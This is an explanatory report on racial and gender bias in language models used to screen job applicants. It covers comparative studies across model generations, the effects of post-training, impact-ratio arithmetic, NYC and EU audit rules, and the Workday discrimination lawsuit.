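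In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested whether simple prompts fail to reveal bias in models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a culture description from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, even when the prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

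This is the best evidence that a model that shows no gap under a bare prompt may still show one in real use. But it doesn't necessarily mean that a description of company culture makes a model more biased. If a model accepts nearly every qualified candidate, a small preference rarely changes a decision. An instruction to be selective puts more candidates near the cut-off, where the same preference changes more decisions.

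Karvonen and Marks also found directions in the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were running. The gaps then fell below 2.5% in every case. This suggests that the models were responding to race and gender themselves, not only to quirks of individual names.

### Fourteen models, one prompt

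In June 2026, Gao and colleagues published the broadest comparison of model generations so far. They tested 14 models on the same 24,024 pairs of profiles for entry-level jobs, asking for a yes or no on a phone screen. For gender, they tested 13 of the models on 48,048 pairs. Positive numbers in the table mean that a model favoured White names or men, and negative numbers mean that it favoured Black names or women. Gaps are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

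| Model | Year | Yes rate, race test | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 (1.71 to 2.13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |
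| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | −0.53 (−0.72 to −0.34) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.29 to 0.22) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | −0.68 (−0.93 to −0.43) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 (−0.59 to −0.23) |
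| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 (−0.85 to −0.42) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.03) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year before its release.)

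GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted almost every profile, so its preference for White names is easier to see in its rejections. It rejected about 8% of White-named profiles and 10% of Black-named ones. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. Seven of those nine results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Ten of the 12 newer models in the gender test favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap of all, accepting women about a quarter more often than men.

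The racial and gender gaps are positively correlated across models, which leads Gao and colleagues to suggest that a common mechanism in training shifted models towards both minority and female candidates. But the correlation depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Calculated from the table, it is about 0.31 across all 13 models with both results, and −0.07 without that model.

The test has other limits. Every model received the same short prompt, with no description of the company or instruction to be selective. The researchers switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 family, although an employer might leave it on. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, which found no significant racial or gender gaps, turning on reasoning in two models nearly eliminated a slight advantage for Black applicants. It is also unclear why GPT-oss-120b returned a yes for 13% of profiles in the race test but 45% in the gender test.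 The two tests were supposed to use the same design and prompt, so something else probably differed between them.

### Opposite gaps in different occupations

In November 2026, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan published *Automating inequality?* in PNAS. They had registered the study in May 2024, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024). The six models they tested wrote resumes for men and women in 98 US occupations, then scored the resumes and recommended salaries. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) gives the total as 35,280 resumes, or 60 per model for each occupation.

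*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the average gap in scores between men and women was close to zero, but that it varied by occupation. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10% of jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. In a simulated hiring process, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, so the results are much more recent than most.

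Part of the gap came from how the models wrote the resumes. They more often described women as friendly and willing to help colleagues, and a classifier could identify the intended gender 81% of the time even after the researchers removed names and pronouns. The scoring also contributed, because scores could change when the researchers changed only the stated gender on a finished resume. An employer whose applicants write their own resumes would face only the scoring problem.

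Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that earlier studies contradicted each other because opposite gaps cancel out in an average. This may explain some of the contradictions. In *JobFair*, the disadvantage for men was greatest in healthcare, the industry with the most women, and GPT-3.5 wrote fewer acceptance emails to male than to female applicants for secretarial jobs.

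But other researchers tested for such a reversal and found none. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher both in jobs with many women and in jobs with few, and the models Rozado tested favoured women even in male-dominated occupations. The choice of occupations can't account for those results. Occupation clearly affects the gap in some tests, but nobody has established why it reverses the gap in some and not in others. One possible reason is that models wrote the resumes used in the PNAS study, and the text already contained stereotypes. That can't be the whole explanation, because changing only the stated gender also affected the scores.

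### Did the direction change between model generations?

Gao and colleagues report as their main finding that models switched from favouring White names in 2023 to favouring Black names or neither group from 2024 onwards. Their comparison includes only one older model, GPT-3.5, and other researchers' results for that model don't agree.

| What GPT-3.5 had to do | Result by race | Result by gender |
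|---|---|---|
| Write an acceptance or rejection email | Black and White names within 0.4 points of each other; Hispanic men lowest | Women accepted 2.3 points more often |
| Score a resume from 0 to 100 | Black men lower than White men, Black women higher than White women | Women 0.45 points higher |
| Rate a teaching application from 1 to 5 | Minority applicants moderately higher | Women moderately higher |
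| Say yes or no to a phone screen | White names 2.1 points higher | Men 1.9 points higher |

Three of the four tests found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while the yes-or-no test found that it favoured men. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, so the researchers may have used different ones, and their tasks and prompts also differed. The yes-or-no test's pro-White, pro-male result may therefore be specific to one combination of version and prompt, which makes it weak evidence about 2023 models in general.

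The results from teaching applications also suggest that a model's age doesn't fully explain which group it favours. Six of the eight models that Gaebler and colleagues tested came out in 2023 or earlier, and most of the eight rated minority applicants higher. Newer models have not become steadily more neutral either. GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Gao and colleagues cite the progression from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini as a sign of maturing methods, but three models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

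It is safer to conclude only that large average penalties for Black applicants or women have become hard to find in recent models that judge resumes, and that the remaining gaps more often favour these groups. In FAIRE, four of five models from 2024 scored Black and White applicants almost identically, which also fits this conclusion.

### Does safety training cause the gaps?

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then to follow instructions, answer helpfully and avoid harmful or discriminatory output (post-training). Many researchers suspect that post-training leads models to favour women and minorities. Gao and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because the finished models they compared differ in many ways besides post-training.

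Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten pre-trained models with their post-trained versions. The models chose between two resumes that differed in qualifications and explicitly stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status. Each model made 70,800 choices, one for each of 400 pairs of resumes in 177 occupations.

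The researchers estimated how much each characteristic affected the choice. In a simplified form with only gender and qualifications,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{choose } j)} = \beta\,(f_i - f_j) + \delta\,(q_i - q_j),$$

where $f$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, $q$ measures qualifications, and $\beta$ and $\delta$ are the weights the model gives them. Across 20 post-trained models, $\beta$ was 0.119. If a man and a woman are equally qualified, the model therefore chooses the woman with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.119})$, or 53%. For a Black candidate against an equally qualified White one, the figure is 52%. All 20 models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates.

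In the matched pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%. These percentages are large because the initial advantages were very small. Between equal candidates, models chose the woman about 50.6% of the time before post-training and 53.2% after.

The result is also harder to interpret than the paper's title suggests, because post-training raised the weights on qualifications too, by 235% to 352%. The pre-trained models hardly responded to qualifications, which suggests that their choices were close to random. A model that chooses more randomly will have smaller weights on everything. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by only about 10% to 50%. Post-training may therefore have produced much of the effect by making the models capable of the task and so revealing a weak preference they already had.

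The experiment also tested post-training as a whole, which includes more than safety training. Wang, Shen and Thaler therefore examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model with public training data. Examples that advocated equality dealt with race and gender more often than with disability, and on average the post-trained models penalised disabled candidates. This fits the theory that safety data shape the gaps, but three groups are too few to show it. A proper test would train the same model with and without those examples and compare the two versions' hiring decisions.

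### How much depends on the prompt, the cue and the question?

Changing the prompt while keeping the same model had little effect in one study and reversed a result in another. GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minorities by similar amounts when Gaebler and colleagues reworded their instructions in four ways, added guidance on discrimination law, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. In the email experiment, Mistral 7B accepted White women slightly more often than White men (77.3% against 76.5%) when the prompt left out the applicant's qualifications. When the prompt called the applicant "somewhat qualified", the model accepted 42.9% of White women and 52.8% of White men.

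The results may differ because the models received different amounts of information about the candidates. Gaebler and colleagues supplied full resumes and, in their main test, interview transcripts. With that much information, a name may affect the model's output less than it does in an email prompt that contains a name and two words about qualifications. This explanation is a guess, because no one has varied the amount of information across both designs.

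Telling a model to be fair does not reliably reduce bias. In the PNAS study, asking for gender neutrality changed almost nothing, while asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that instructing older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion did not consistently reduce gender gaps.

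Results also depend on how a test signals an applicant's group. The PNAS researchers first stated each applicant's gender, then used a man's or woman's name instead. In occupations with large gender pay gaps, five of the six models still recommended lower salaries for women when only the name signalled gender, while GPT-5.4 recommended higher ones. Wang, Shen and Thaler used only explicit labels, which rarely appear on US resumes, so their results may not apply when names are the only signal.

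Finally, a model can favour a group on one question and penalise it on another. Gerszberg and colleagues showed models the same resumes and asked separately whether to hire the candidate and what to pay. The models were 14% more likely to hire women but, on average, offered them less pay, by under three cents on the dollar. The PNAS study found a pay gap in the same direction, averaging 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. Age can matter too. Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote resumes that made women look younger and less experienced, and it gave older men higher ratings. A test limited to hiring decisions for young applicants would miss both the pay gap and the bias against older women.

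### Two readings of a gap that favours women or minorities

One possible explanation is that developers have overcorrected for bias. Wang and colleagues call the lower rankings of men in *JobFair* "overdebiasing", and Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that a model may overcompensate when a question seems to risk a biased answer. On this view, the gap is discrimination against White or male applicants. Gao and colleagues don't commit to that cause, but they also consider the result unfair, arguing that a screener that favours either group fails to treat applicants equally.

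The other explanation is that the model infers greater ability from the same credentials when the applicant is a woman or Black. If these applicants face more obstacles on the way to a given job title, reaching it may be evidence of greater ability. Economists have described human evaluators who reason this way. An inference of this kind should produce a larger advantage when the credentials are strong and a smaller one, or even a penalty, when they are missing, whereas a flat bonus for a group should be the same whatever is on the resume.

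Wang, Shen and Thaler's results partly support the second reading. Post-trained models gave more weight to general skills and work experience when the candidate was a woman or Black. When a resume had no work experience, which also hid the candidate's general skills, the models penalised women and Black candidates more than men and White candidates. A flat bonus would not produce this pattern. But the researchers had no data on how well any candidate would perform, so they could not tell whether the models' inferences were accurate. Even an accurate inference about a group could still be unfair to a White man with the same resume who had overcome obstacles of his own.

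These gaps would offset discrimination by human employers only for applicants who faced both, for instance when a model screened the resumes and a biased manager chose from its shortlist. The two effects are similar in size in one comparison. The post-trained models chose Black candidates about 8% more often than equally qualified White ones, while the large US employers in the 2022 field study contacted White applicants about 9% more often than Black ones. But a model that favours Black applicants on average may still put Black men at a disadvantage, as GPT-3.5 did even though it gave Black women higher scores than White women.

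## What does a score gap mean for shortlists and for discrimination law?

Score gaps in tests of recent models are usually small, but even a small gap can change who gets an interview, especially when the employer interviews few applicants. Suppose one group's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 8, and an equally qualified second group's scores follow the same distribution shifted down by one point. An employer who interviews everyone above 85 will interview 10.6% of the first group and 8.5% of the second. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 0.80. If the cut-off is 67 instead, the rates are 84% and 81%, and the ratio is 0.96.

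For a mean $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$, a score gap $\delta$ and a cut-off $c$, the formula is

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \mu + \delta}{\sigma}\right)}{1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \mu}{\sigma}\right)},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the ratio for gaps of different sizes.

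| Cut-off | Higher-scoring group interviewed | Ratio, 0.3-point gap | Ratio, 1-point gap | Ratio, 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 84.1% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 75 | 50.0% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 10.6% | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 91 | 2.3% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The impact ratio falls as the employer becomes more selective, but the percentage-point difference in selection rates does not necessarily grow. With a one-point score gap and a cut-off of 67, the employer rejects 19.1% of the lower-scoring group and 15.9% of the other. This 3.2-point difference is easy to overlook when the impact ratio is 0.96. At a cut-off of 85, the difference is only 2.1 points.

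These figures assume that both groups' scores are equally spread out, that the employer applies a fixed cut-off and considers nothing else, and that every member of the second group loses exactly one point. The last assumption is doubtful. If a tenth of the group lost ten points and the rest lost nothing, the average gap would still be one point, but the ratio at a cut-off of 85 would be 0.91 instead of 0.80. Many models also give round scores more often, so moving the cut-off by one point can admit or exclude many applicants at once. A tester who has the individual scores can avoid the formula by applying the employer's cut-off to both versions of each resume and counting how many pass.

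### The four-fifths rule

US agencies have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, which is why people call it the four-fifths rule. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, combine it with a test of statistical significance:

$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}.$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are their numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate for both groups combined. They count a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and $z$ is at least 1.96.

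This test needs a lot of data because real applicants don't come in matched pairs. An employer would need about 3,000 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between selection rates of 10.6% and 8.5%. A perturbation test could detect the one-point score gap that produces this difference with about 125 resumes, if the paired differences had a standard deviation of 4 points.

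A ratio above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, doesn't rule out discrimination. The ratio of Black to White callback rates was 0.67 in the 2004 correspondence study and 0.92 in the 2022 study. The 2022 ratio is above the threshold, yet that study is strong evidence that some large employers treated applicants with distinctively Black names worse.

Gaps of similar size in percentage points can also have different impact ratios. GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap in the test by Gao and colleagues was about as large as the one in the 2022 field study. But the model accepted nearly every profile, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, much closer to equality than the employers' 0.92.

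### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In a disparate impact case, applicants must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then argue that the practice is job-related and necessary, and the applicants can respond that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

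A perturbation test is most relevant to a claim of disparate treatment. If the same resume scores lower under a Black name, a difference in experience can't explain the gap. But such a claim generally also requires proof of intent, and a score gap doesn't show what the people who built or bought the tool intended. An employer who saw such a result and kept using the tool would probably find it harder to deny intent than one who never tested it.

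The test is weaker evidence about disparate impact because it leaves out the ways real applicants differ. Suppose a tool ignores names but deducts 8 points for a long career gap, and 40% of women and 10% of men have one. With the score distribution used above and a cut-off of 85, the employer would interview 6.8% of women and 9.6% of men, an impact ratio of 0.71, but a name-swap test would find no score gap.

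Schools and writing style can have the same effect. Derek Mobley, a Black man suing the software company Workday, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, on his resume. The plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Perturbation tests can still help explain such a disparity. A tester can add a career gap to a set of resumes, measure how many points the scores drop on average, and multiply that drop by the difference between men and women in how common career gaps are. In the invented example, this gives 8 × (0.40 − 0.10), or an average difference of 2.4 points. The calculation needs data on real applicants, and it doesn't settle whether the employer has a good reason to penalise career gaps.

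Federal enforcement of disparate impact law is uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order put disparate impact liability under scrutiny, with unclear consequences for employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, published guidance on assessing the adverse impact of AI tools but later deleted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Neither step repealed the law, and applicants can still sue.

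### What records of real applicants show

Bommasani and colleagues studied actual outcomes using records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model trained for the position used the results to recommend or not recommend them. Because the tool did not use language models to score resumes, the findings can't be used to estimate bias in resume scoring, but they show that outcome data can reveal things a name swap can't.

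When the researchers pooled all the positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Black applicants had the lowest impact ratio, 0.90. The results differed when the researchers analysed each position separately, as they argue the US guidelines call for. After correcting for multiple tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, against Asian applicants in 5.3% and against White applicants in 0.5%.

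Pooling positions can hide such disparities because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, as gender gaps can across occupations. In the pymetrics data, even grouping positions by broad occupation hid nearly all the adverse impact.

About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. (The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, describes the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but that share is 31% in the paper.) If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

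A name-swap test could not have found these disparities, because the models scored only how applicants played the games. The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model during development. But the outcome data don't show why the groups' results differed. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would do the job, so they couldn't tell whether the disparities were justified. They also lacked race data for about 60% of applicants, and analysed only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

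The records also let the researchers track individual applicants across employers. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than independent decisions would produce. When the researchers applied the same method to the 2022 correspondence study, repeated rejections were no more common than expected by chance.

They then simulated what would have happened if 939 applicants had applied much more widely. An applicant would have needed 25 applications for a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. This may be partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. Applicants also reuse resumes, so if many employers rely on the same language model, a name that lowers an applicant's score at one company may well lower it at the next.

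### Do human reviewers correct a biased tool?

An employer may argue that a score gap does little harm because a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, tested this in an experiment with 528 people. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five resumes and choose three candidates to interview. The candidates were all men, with names and club memberships that signalled their race, and each participant compared White candidates with Black, Asian or Hispanic ones. The 16 occupations ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner.

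The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were. Each participant made choices without AI, with neutral recommendations, and with moderately and severely biased ones. In the severe condition, the AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs and only non-White candidates for low-status jobs, or the reverse.

People chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, their choices shifted towards whichever group the AI favoured. When the bias was severe, they chose the favoured candidates about 90% of the time, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Hiring experience made no clear difference. First taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status made people up to 13% more likely to select candidates who went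 against the stereotype for the job.

This is good evidence that human review doesn't reliably remove a large bias, but the experiment gave participants little reason to reject the AI's advice. The resumes were of similar quality by design, so accepting a recommendation didn't mean choosing a weaker candidate. In real hiring, a recruiter may notice that a candidate the AI rejected is clearly better.

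The simulated AI's biases were also much larger than most gaps found in recent models. Even in the moderate condition, 83.5% of recommendations favoured White candidates when they competed with Black candidates for high-status jobs. The researchers based this condition on the same procedure that produced Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% figure. If they treated shares of significant tests as recommendation rates, the simulated AI would have been far more biased than the models it was meant to imitate. Participants saw recommendations rather than scores, so the results don't show how a recruiter would respond to a score of 84 instead of 85.

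### What New York City and the EU require

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool without an independent, published bias audit, as *BiasLab* (2026) notes. The law took effect in July 2023. Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

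Using the median as the cutoff can make a tool look fairer than it is in practice. In the example at the start of this section, the one-point gap would give an impact ratio of about 0.9 at the median. If an employer interviewed only applicants who scored above 85, the same scores would give a ratio of 0.80.

Pooling data from several employers can also hide disparities. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from multiple employers, and that the guidance's worked example appears to merge them. An audit that pooled the pymetrics data this way would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed the disparities in individual positions. The law also sets no minimum ratio, and employers have considerable discretion in deciding whether it covers them.

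These audits use outcome data, which can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of a school or a career gap. A perturbation test can separate these effects, but it doesn't replace the ratios the city requires.

The EU's AI Act is broader and classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, examine training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Employers who use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. The Act mentions the danger that people will rely too heavily on a system's output, as they did in the University of Washington experiment. It doesn't prescribe an impact ratio or a name-swap test, though a provider could use either as part of its evidence.

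Bommasani and colleagues say these duties begin to apply on 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for hiring systems to December 2027 at the latest, so employers should check the current timetable.

### Where the Workday case stands

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its software. The court is still deciding which claims can proceed and who can join them. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and the company denies that they do. The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate impact claims to continue. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence of how the tools affected groups of real applicants, which a name-swap test alone could not provide.

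On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled on Workday's latest motion to dismiss parts of the case. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state. She also allowed a disability claim alleging that software can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans on procedural grounds, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

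An earlier ruling, on 29 May, limited the evidence available to the plaintiffs. Workday had tested its tools for bias, but a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and the purpose of the testing was legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. If companies follow this advice, perturbation tests of the tools employers actually use, which are the most relevant tests, may never become public.

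The court must next decide whether the applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age part of the case, which Lin provisionally allowed to proceed as a collective action in May 2025. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes for other claims, including race and sex discrimination. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports.

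Workday argues that each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, so the court would have to examine the decisions job by job. But in her 2025 ruling on the age claim, quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Lin wrote that differences between individual units do not defeat an initial case if statistics can prove the net effect of a unified policy. Proving a net effect may be difficult, because the pymetrics results show that a tool can have an adverse impact in many positions and still pass the four-fifths rule overall.

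Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and could not analyse age because the data didn't include it. It adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence in either direction. Employers using Workday's recruiting software received about 13 applications for every job offer in 2024, so most applications would have failed anyway, and people who join such a lawsuit are likely to have been rejected. Comparing selection rates by race, sex and age, with and without the features, would be far more informative. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests and the plaintiffs' arguments on 9 March 2027.
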